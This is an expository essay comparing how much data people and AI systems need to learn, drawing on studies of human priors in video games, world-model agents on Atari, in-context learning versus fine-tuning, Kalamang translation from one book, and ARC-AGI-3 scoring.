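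The savings also depend on new tasks resembling the old ones. Even a Bayes-optimal network has this limit, because it is optimal only on average over the tasks it trained on. Lake and Baroni report that their method doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalisation the network hasn't practised.

Finn and colleagues' network could therefore look as quick as a person if we count only the five drawings it needs, or very slow if we count the 1.9 million practice tasks it needed first. Similarly, we can count a teenager's driving experience from the first lesson or from birth.

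Counting from birth treats all of childhood as practice for driving, though it also prepared the teenager for everything else. If those 90,000 waking hours served a thousand skills equally, driving's share would be 90 hours. The thousand is only an illustration, but dividing the hours fairly requires some estimate of how many skills they served, and so does dividing a language model's trillions of tokens. A ratio of human to machine data therefore means little unless it is reported with the range of tasks that each learner's earlier experience supports. That range is very wide for people, while each network in this section was tested on one narrow family of tasks.

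Meta-learning also weakens the argument that people learn quickly because they have a better basic learning algorithm. Gradient descent is slow, yet it has produced networks that learn from a handful of examples, and a slow outer loop, such as evolution, could have done the same for people. To distinguish a better algorithm from a better-matched prior, researchers would have to test people and machines on tasks equally far from what each has practised, but nobody has a full list of what evolution and childhood have covered.

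## Video games with human assumptions removed or added

One way to measure a prior is to make it useless and see how much more slowly people learn. Video games suit this because a designer can make a ladder unrecognisable while keeping the route to the exit the same.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used a small platform game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. The player moves a figure with the arrow keys, climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. The only reward comes at the door, and every death restarts the game. They made several versions with the same shortest route and recruited a different group of 120 people online for each. They told players which keys to use and to finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

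| Version | Change | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meaning reversed | Dangers look like treats; the key and door look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects hidden | Plain blocks, plus decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
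| Usable surfaces hidden | Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Similarity hidden | Surfaces hidden, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Odd ladders | Climbing takes alternate left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Sideways gravity | The whole screen turns 90 degrees | about 3 | – | – |
| Reversed keys | Each arrow key does the opposite | about 3 | – | – |
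| All object cues hidden | Meaning, objects, surfaces and similarity together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. The plain blocks still stood out, so people went to look at them. The decoys removed that clue too.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors, such as "distinct things are worth exploring" and "things that look alike behave alike", matter more than knowing what a key is for. They add that infants seem to acquire these priors in roughly the order of their importance in the game. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks, because the version with decoys also hid meanings, and the version with mismatched platforms also hid surfaces. Each change added a fairly similar delay: 2.5 minutes for meaning, 3.4 for objects, and 2.9 each for surfaces and similarity.

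The version without any object cues was so unpleasant that many people quit, and the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the 20-minute average leaves out the people who gave up, it understates the difficulty.

### A learner without those assumptions

The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent with an added reward for curiosity. The main game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one, which took the agent about 4 million actions. Hiding meaning, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of actions, probably because the agent used a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image. So even this supposedly blank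 learner had one of the human priors. (These averages cover only runs in which the agent succeeded.)

Machines that rely on human-like knowledge perform worse when it stops being useful. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) used a pretrained model that understands images to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again. The researchers then drew keys as lava and doors as boxes, but only in the images given to the pretrained model. The agent still played the normal game, yet it learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

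Priors can also hurt people's performance in an ordinary-looking game. Dubey and colleagues put a robot and a princess on a screen with rewards hidden in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### What removing priors leaves behind

Even the 20-minute version kept normal gravity and arrow keys. The LessWrong essay points out that players also still had basic vision, a sense of space, and intuitions about cause and effect and about objects continuing to exist. They also knew that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues built a harder version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, but they report only their own attempts at it. They found it extremely hard, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

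The smaller game gives a rough idea of how much of people's advantage remains when object cues are hidden. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers hid what objects meant and which surfaces were usable. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so people's advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Nobody tested people on the smaller game with every object cue hidden, but if that slowed them elevenfold, as in the main game, they would need about 33,000 actions. The agent would need about 8 million without similarity cues, so people would still be more than 200 times as efficient.

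That remaining advantage could come from the priors left in place, a better learning algorithm or both, and removal experiments can't separate these explanations. They also don't show how a person with no priors would learn, because part of the delay comes from a prior that has become misleading. A decoy block, for example, attracts people because they expect distinct things to matter. The experiments do show that people depend heavily on priors, and that some very general ones matter at least as much as knowledge of keys and spikes.

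### Building the assumptions in

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues gave a program called EMPA basic human assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals, then compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games. All the objects were plain coloured blocks, so nobody could guess what they did from their appearance. People typically learned a game in several hundred actions.

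EMPA works in a cycle:

1. It considers possible rules for how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. It starts with every set of rules equally likely and uses Bayes' rule to update on what it sees.
2. It looks for an event that would tell it something new, usually contact between two kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, and makes that a goal.
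3. It simulates sequences of moves under the most probable rules, giving itself credit for partial progress towards winning or towards an informative event.
4. It carries out the best plan and makes a new one if the game departs from its predictions.

With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules, so specifying one takes about 125 bits. EMPA can still learn quickly because it assumes that any two kinds of object always interact the same way, except when the outcome depends on what the player is carrying. Ten kinds make only 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen collisions can determine most of the rules.

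Tsividis and colleagues scored efficiency by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds. DDQN, a standard deep-learning agent that starts from random weights, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

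EMPA's prior clearly contributed much to its performance, but the designers supplied that prior and fitted it closely to the test. EMPA describes rules in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, the language the games were written in. The designers also gave it a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and specified from the start which object it controlled and which were walls. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA could have learned those last two facts with more computation. They leave open whether the approach would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely, and where people's own priors come from.

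Other tests of EMPA show that a good set of hypotheses wasn't enough. With random moves in place of its deliberate exploration, or without its aids to planning, EMPA failed to win many games, about as often as DDQN, even though it still had the same possible rules to choose from. How it chose what to try next was therefore a large part of its efficiency.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion with Byrnes argued that the human algorithm is probably an ordinary one, because people stop looking impressive when they lose their priors, and known algorithms match people when given good priors. Another participant objected that EMPA doesn't use deep learning and so can't explain a gap between people and deep learning. EMPA's failures without its special exploration and planning methods are a stronger objection, because they suggest that an ordinary way of choosing actions would not have matched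 people, even with the right hypotheses. One could count those methods as part of the prior, but then the claim that "only the prior matters" leaves very little for an algorithm to do.

### Where newer programs get their assumptions

Later researchers have tried to make the built-in knowledge less specific. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent that assumes a scene consists of objects, which move in a few simple ways and occasionally affect one another. The agent learned simple games from the screen image within 10,000 steps. However, its designers also made the ten test games, and gave them single-coloured shapes and few interactions. Scores improved on most games when the designers set by hand, for each game, how close two objects must be to interact.

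Another approach is to have a language model write the rules. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) consider the languages used by programs like EMPA too restrictive, and present TheoryCoder, in which a language model writes a game's rules in Python. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combined many small programs of this kind to model the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from only a few observations. TheoryCoder still needed people to supply abstract ideas such as "open door", and *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) aimed to have the system learn these too. The designers then supply less of the prior, but more of it comes from the language model's training text, which presumably includes a lot about games.

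### Two hours of Atari

Other researchers have tried to make agents learn more from each moment of play without giving them human knowledge. Their usual test is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. According to *World Models* (2026), it became the standard test after SimPLe, a system that alternated between collecting 6,400 frames of real play and practising on 16,000 imagined sequences.

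SimPLe and many of its successors learn a world model, which predicts how the game will respond to each action. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, use one to plan as follows:

1. A network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called the state.
2. A second network takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the reward.
3. Two more networks estimate which actions are promising and how much future reward a state is worth.
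4. Before moving, the agent tries out several actions inside the model and spends most of its simulations on the best ones.
5. It makes the chosen move in the real game and stores the result.
6. Training brings the predictions closer to what really happened, and brings the estimates from step 3 closer to the results of the search.

To score an imagined sequence of H moves, the agent adds up the predicted rewards r and the estimated value V of the state it ends in, counting later amounts for less:

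r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V

If γ is 0.9, a sequence that yields rewards of 0 and then 10, and ends in a state worth 20, scores 0 + 9 + 16.2 = 25.2. A sequence that yields 12 and then 0, and ends in a state worth 5, scores 12 + 0 + 4.05 = 16.05. The agent chooses the first, although the second yields a reward sooner.

This saves data because the agent learns how the game works from every real move, even one that earns no reward. The agent also searches again from old positions using its improved model, so it can learn something new from the same move many times. But errors in the model carry over into what it learns from these searches, so Wang and colleagues rely on real rewards early in training and for the most recent play.

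EfficientZero V2 had a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43 across 26 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Breakout and Demon Attack contribute about two-fifths of that mean. The agent beat the human score on 15 of the games. It earned 100 points on Private Eye, where the human earned 69,571, and none on Freeway, where the human earned about 30. Both games require many correct moves before the first reward, and an agent that explores without knowing what a road or a clue is may never get that far. But the agent also earned less than a third of the human score on Ms. Pac-Man, which gives points constantly, so poor exploration isn't its only weakness.

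*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that the human players could also practise each game within the same limit. The study's agent scored 110% of the human level using one model for all 26 games, whereas most earlier agents learned each game separately. Neither result means that an agent learns as people do, because the people started with all the prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues tried to mask.

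### Whether imagined games count as data

An agent with a world model may practise for far more than the two hours it spends playing the real game. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that if the model is accurate enough, the agent can learn what to do entirely inside it and needs the real game only to build the model. The extra practice can take a lot of computing. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) retrained several such agents on one graphics card. DreamerV3 took about four hours per game, and DIAMOND took about 150.

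Byrnes thinks leaving out imagined play is reasonable for an engineer who has plenty of computing power but little data, but mostly beside the point in a comparison with people. Someone who plays chess in their head or goes over an embarrassing memory is barely paying attention to their senses, so for people this kind of practice replaces new data instead of adding to it. Another participant asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes doesn't find that plausible, but neither offered a measurement.

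Only real play should count towards the data a task requires, because imagined games contain no information about the rules beyond what the agent got from real play and its prior. If an event never occurred in the real data, practising inside the model is unlikely to prepare the agent for it. But an agent that needs thousands of imagined games to learn from two hours of real play isn't learning in the way a person appears to, so a comparison of learning methods should report that practice as computation.

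Recorded play makes the data even harder to count. According to the LessWrong essay, Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, without playing the real game during training. The recordings showed it what skilled players do, which is a large part of what a beginner has to discover.

### People, planners and pretrained models on the same games

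*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far, using twelve games from the same family as EMPA's and recordings of 32 people playing them. It tested DDQN, EfficientZero V2, EMPA and eight language models trained to reason before answering. The language models received each object's colour and position as text and kept a record of earlier moves and reasoning, but their weights didn't change.

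The researchers measured how far each learner's times to a first win differed from people's, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match. DDQN scored 3.07 and EfficientZero V2 scored 3.22, counting its practice on easier material. EMPA scored 0.49, and the language models ranged from 0.28 to 0.65. Planning in a learned world model, which had worked so well on Atari, did not bring learning closer to human speed on these games. The learners that came close started with relevant knowledge, either from their designers or from pretraining.

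These times count only levels that a learner eventually won. People solved 75% of levels, the best language model 65%, EMPA 64% and DDQN 28%. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the language model closest to people in speed, wasn't among the three with the highest solve rates. People also improved more after a first win, needing a median of 32 steps for each later win on the same level, compared with 45 to 88 for the language models. Some of the models repeated their first winning route, even after their output described a shorter one.

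Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control what the language models had learned in pretraining, which may have included similar games. The prompt also described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. The language models also learn differently from EfficientZero V2. They reason in words about a record of the game, while EfficientZero V2 has to adjust its weights. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the language models' speed comes from the prior alone.

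## How pretrained models learn something new

The amount of data a pretrained language model needs to learn something new depends on whether it learns in context, through fine-tuning or through reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the same models needed two repetitions of some new facts to learn them in context and 35 to learn them through fine-tuning.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

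Suppose a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it specifically to name nationalities. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer an explanation. Most documents follow some underlying pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can treat the examples in a prompt as evidence in the same way. Its prediction is then

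p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The integral averages the predictions of all the concepts, weighting each concept by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept). The second factor is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in pretraining.

This would explain why a few examples can be enough. Suppose each example is twice as probable under the right concept as under its only serious rival, but the rival was 1,000 times more common in pretraining. After ten examples, the two concepts are about equally probable, since 2^10 is 1,024. After seven more, the right concept is over 100 times more probable than the rival. If the rival had been a million times more common, the two would be about equally probable after 20 examples.

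Prompts differ from ordinary text, though, which rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy still approaches the best possible as examples accumulate, if each example gives more information about the concept than these jumps obscure. Longer examples help because they give more of that information. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the right concept was part of it.

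They tested the theory by pretraining small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all the pretraining text came from one concept, extra examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed on concepts missing from pretraining, as expected if those concepts had a prior of zero.

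### Evidence for and against the Bayesian account

Later experiments with small networks mostly support the theory. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal et al., 2025) tested small transformers on problems that have a known Bayesian answer and too many possible cases to memorise. The networks' probabilities matched the exact answer to within about a thousandth of a bit.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) found that a network can switch between two priors. In one experiment, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. It can assume that the urn is one it saw in training, or that any mixture of balls is possible. Both strategies are Bayesian, but only the second works well on a new urn. Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they used the first strategy, and networks trained on many behaved as if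 they used the second. Networks trained on an intermediate number started close to the second strategy and moved towards the first as training continued. More training on the same tasks can therefore make a model worse at learning new ones.

The evidence from large language models is less favourable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner should have if the order of its data doesn't matter. Imagine a model that has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial. Its forecast for patient 51 should be the same as its forecast for patient 100, because it knows nothing that distinguishes them. In symbols,

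p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

If the model makes up results for patients 51 to 99, its forecast for patient 100 should stay the same on average, since invented patients add no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all broke this rule in some tests, usually when the invented sequence was long. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

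Their result counts against the claim that these models treat examples as interchangeable draws. It is less damaging to Xie and colleagues, whose model has a prior over whole documents, in which order does matter. In their experiment, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. But this defence makes the theory much less informative, because if a model can have any prior over documents, nobody can predict how many examples it will need without first measuring that prior. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also points out that the 2021 proof doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

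A pretrained model can also fail to update on simple evidence until someone trains it to. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had a model recommend one of three flights, see which one the traveller chose, and try again with new flights. Over five rounds, the model should work out how much the traveller cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The main model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, agreed with an ideal Bayesian program only about a third of the time, which is chance. Agreement rose to 69% after fine-tuning on the traveller's real choices, and to 84% after fine-tuning on the Bayesian program's recommendations. The test favours the second method because it measures agreement with the program the model was trained to copy. Still, both results show that fine-tuning can improve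 how a model learns from its input, as well as what it knows.

### People and models learning the same ranking

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) compared people with language models that learned the same material in context or by fine-tuning. The learners had to discover an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy took first, third and fifth place in some order, and Einstein and Elvis Presley took second and fourth. Learners saw only eight true-or-false statements, all about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein". Each pair of names always appeared in the same order.

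The 72 people went through the statements 20 times and saw the right answer after each response. The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. For in-context learning, the statements and their answers accumulated in the prompt over five repetitions. For fine-tuning, the models went through the statements 75 times. In-context learning passed 90% accuracy within two repetitions, while people took ten on average and fine-tuning took 35.

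The learners then judged all 40 possible statements about the five names, without feedback. Some statements reversed a familiar pair, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln" for learners who had been taught that Lincoln was better than Einstein. Others compared people who weren't neighbours, which required combining several facts. Fine-tuned models judged the familiar statements perfectly but were at chance on the reversed ones.

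| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% | Test score, Einstein above Presley | Test score, Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 79% | 73% |

In-context learning scored higher on the test than fine-tuning but lower than people, even when the models could reason in writing before they answered.

Han and McClelland also conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more than the people. Most learners presumably expect Einstein to be better at chess than Presley. The fine-tuned models did worse when the ranking contradicted such expectations, but their average fell by about six points, compared with about five for people. The drop was statistically significant only for the models, whose scores also varied much less. The evidence is better for in-context learning, where the models were very sensitive to the expected order when one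 or two names separated the pair, and people were less so. Confirming the difference would take a larger group of people.

The human scores also leave out 18 of the 72 people, who had not learned the original statements well enough. Of the other 54, 37 reported that they had the whole ranking in mind during the test, though nobody had told them to build one. These people were faster and about ten points more accurate than the rest. When Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking as a single line of text, it answered almost perfectly, but it had not worked out the ranking from the separate statements.

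Both of the models' routes started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference between two repetitions and 35 must come from how the models learned. It's one of the clearest cases in which the learning procedure alone makes a difference.

However, the figure of 35 depends on the training settings. Han and McClelland tried only a few combinations, and each batch seems to have contained all the statements, so each repetition changed the weights only once. Smaller batches or larger steps might have reduced the number. The models date from 2024, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones. Current models, which train heavily on step-by-step reasoning, might well write out the ranking unprompted.

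More recent comparisons suggest that the best method depends on the number of examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning often beat in-context learning with as few as 10 to 100 examples, across tasks that included 23 difficult reasoning problems. Combining the two, by fine-tuning a model with examples in its prompt, did at least as well as the better method alone. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages. Fine-tuning was usually better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods were about equal on altered versions of it. Repeating examples in the prompt made in-context learning worse in this study, although it had helped in the chess task.

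### Learning a language from one book

Learning a real language is a harder test. Models can't have learned much Kalamang in pretraining, because the language has almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues created Machine Translation from One Book, a test that supplies a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and several hundred translated sentences. They also tested a person who had learned the language from the same materials. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a reference translation. The best model scored about 45 both into Kalamang and into English, while the person scored 57 into Kalamang and 52 into English.

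Given the same new material, the best model of 2023 did worse than one person, but not hopelessly worse. The scores don't show how much more data the model would have needed to catch up, because nobody measured either learner's progress page by page. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) also criticise the human comparison in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* The person may have kept learning from examples during the test, which had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. In a later study by Google's Gemini team, the same person, who wasn't fluent, rated translations that included their own.

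Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of the book a model learns from by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the translated examples and the grammar explanations separately. Their scoring method also accounts for word order, so their scores aren't comparable with those from 2023.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
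| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same sentences with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book but added almost nothing to translation quality beyond what the examples provided. When translating into Kalamang, a small translation model fine-tuned on the book's example sentences scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) found a similar result for Kanuri. Adding a grammar to the translated sentences slightly lowered the scores, though mostly within the margin of error.

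This matters for sample efficiency because one explained rule can replace many examples if the learner can apply it. A person told that the verb comes last doesn't need 50 sentences to work out the rule. If models get little from explanations, they have to infer each rule from examples, which takes more data. But the book is a poor test of this because its author wrote it for linguists, not language learners, and no one measured how much the explanations helped the human learner. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old and fairly small model, so the result may not hold for current ones.

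### The price of each added skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that pretrained models still learn inefficiently. His evidence is that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to teach a model each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The experts write example answers, grading guides and explanations of their reasoning. They include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers who write realistic securities filings. Patel says the companies that supply this data earn billions of dollars a year.

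Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the task once in a million, that chance is 0.1%, and training will almost always have nothing to reward. Expert examples make correct attempts frequent enough for practice to begin, so a model with a weak prior needs expert data as well as attempts.

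Patel's evidence shows what companies buy, which may be more than their models need. A company that sells a model to thousands of law firms wants it to be reliable on every kind of filing, while a trainee at one firm can ask a colleague. Extra examples are worth buying as long as they improve the product, even if the first hundred produced most of the improvement. Testing his claim would require teaching a pretrained model and an educated adult the same new skill and plotting both learning curves. The chess experiment does this on a tiny scale, and there fine-tuning needed 3.5 times as many repetitions as people did, which is a real disadvantage but far smaller than a thousandfold.

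Reinforcement learning also yields little information for the computing it uses. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025):

- In pretraining, the model receives a correct answer after every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The model can already partly predict the next token, so for most of training the answer tells it only about 3 bits.
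- In reinforcement learning on tasks with a right or wrong result, the model receives at most 1 bit per attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks that take a million tokens, it's a millionth of a bit.

The ratio is therefore about 30,000 for the shorter attempts and 3 million for the longer ones. Ord gives a rounder range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A result carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, and at a success rate of 1% it carries about 0.08 bits on average.

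These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord gives several reasons to treat them with caution. Graders can give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. The bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. His estimates of attempt length come from models from 2024 and 2025.

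Ord's ratio also measures information per unit of computation, not sample efficiency. The model writes its own attempts, so people only need to supply the task and a way of checking the answer. If we count only what people supply, a mathematics problem that a model attempts 1,000 times is one example. Similarly, AlphaZero needed no human games. Patel's argument is therefore about how much expert work training requires, while Ord's is about how much computation it requires.

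Ord suspects that the low yield makes reinforcement learning narrow. Pretraining improved models at thousands of things that nobody had in mind, whereas DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at one game and often got worse at learning another. If he is right, reinforcement learning adds skills without adding much to the general prior that makes the next skill easier to learn. It may still be broader than fine-tuning, though. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found some evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better, while fine-tuned models tend to memorise their training data.

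### Whether in-context learning is the fair comparison

A common reply to Patel is that he compares a person's quick learning with the wrong process. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), an online discussion of his essay, one reader argues that the direct equivalent is in-context learning, which needs only a few examples and can teach a model a new programming language. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the same case. It says a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow a project's local conventions within a session. The essay presents these as familiar observations and gives no measurements. In the chess experiment, in-context learning was five times as fast as human learning, which supports these observations for simple facts.

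The usual objection is that none of this learning lasts beyond the session, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls "long-term memory loss". A programmer who learns a language this month still knows it next month and can build on it. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), Byrnes argues that storage isn't the only limit. A person's brain keeps changing as they learn, perhaps through millions of small updates, and he thinks a network with frozen weights can't reproduce the effects of all those changes through its temporary activity alone.

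*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the opposite view, that a long context and good written notes can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. Notes work for something like the chess ranking, which fits on one line, but they work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The length of the context is also limited. Gemini 1.5 Flash can take in a million tokens at once, which is about ten times the length of the Kalamang grammar but only about half a percent of the 200 million tokens of language that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

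Whether it matters how long a skill lasts depends on the purpose of the comparison. Sample efficiency doesn't measure retention. Han and McClelland tested people after a break of only 20 arithmetic questions, so their experiment doesn't show that people would have remembered the ranking a week later. In-context learning seems the right match for what a person learns in a single session. It isn't the right match for learning over a career, because a person's early lessons become part of the prior for later ones, while a model loses what it learned in context unless someone saves it.

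Developers could close this gap by moving what a model learns in context into its weights. One obstacle is that training on new material tends to damage older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the usual remedy, retraining on all the old data plus the new, to repeating all of driving school to learn parallel parking. *SIEVE* (2026) presents a method for training the content of a text into a model's weights from little data, and uses the Kalamang book as one test. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan described experiments on whether in-context learning can reduce the damage. The idea is that a model that has correctly inferred its current task can limit its updates to the weights that matter for that task. In December 2026, Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie*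 reported on an open language model that analyses its own mistakes and changes its own weights. If such methods become reliable, a model could learn a skill from a few examples and keep it, and it would be much harder to attribute Patel's hundreds of experts to a limit on what models can learn.

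## People and AI models on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3

An unfamiliar game is a good test of learning within one session, because players need what they learn only until the game ends. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 such games for people and AI models, and a player's score depends on how many moves they need. Every leading model scored under 1% in March 2026, but several models scored 97% or more by November.

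### The games and their first players

The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small studio to design the games. Each one shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player moves, so fast reflexes don't help. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The first level is easy, and in later levels players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

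The designers tried to require only core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can rotate or enclose each other, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They used no words, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore have no keys or ladders like those Dubey and colleagues had to disguise in their game. The designers also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

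About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt per game, usually of up to 20 minutes, and the Foundation accepted a game only if at least two people finished it. It calls the games 100% solvable by humans, which is true in that sense, but most attempts failed. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, according to the records in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

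### From moves to a score

An action is anything a player does that affects the game, such as a key press or a click. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level also counts. Reasoning, writing notes and running code don't count. Counting only actions suits a comparison of how much data learners need, because only an action can reveal something new about the game. But it favours models, which have plenty of time to think, over people in a 20-minute session.

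If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

The Foundation squares the ratio of the baseline number of actions to the model's number, to penalise trial and error more heavily. With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The Foundation also caps the score for each level at 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finished all five levels with twice as many actions as people would score 25%.

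A score therefore can't be converted into a ratio of human to machine data. Official tests stop a model once it has used about five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. A model would score 0.27% overall if it cleared only the first level of every five-level game at that slowest pace, or if it cleared the first level of one game out of 25 at human speed and nothing else.

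### The change of baseline in April 2026

At first, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best person took. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median for people who completed the level, because the best performances depended too much on luck. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, and estimates that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores.

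This change matters little for the early results. In March, The Decoder reported scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. The Foundation's April paper lists scores between 0.1% and 0.5% for the same models. All four stayed under 1% even with the change, so an easier baseline can't explain the later rise to nearly 100%.

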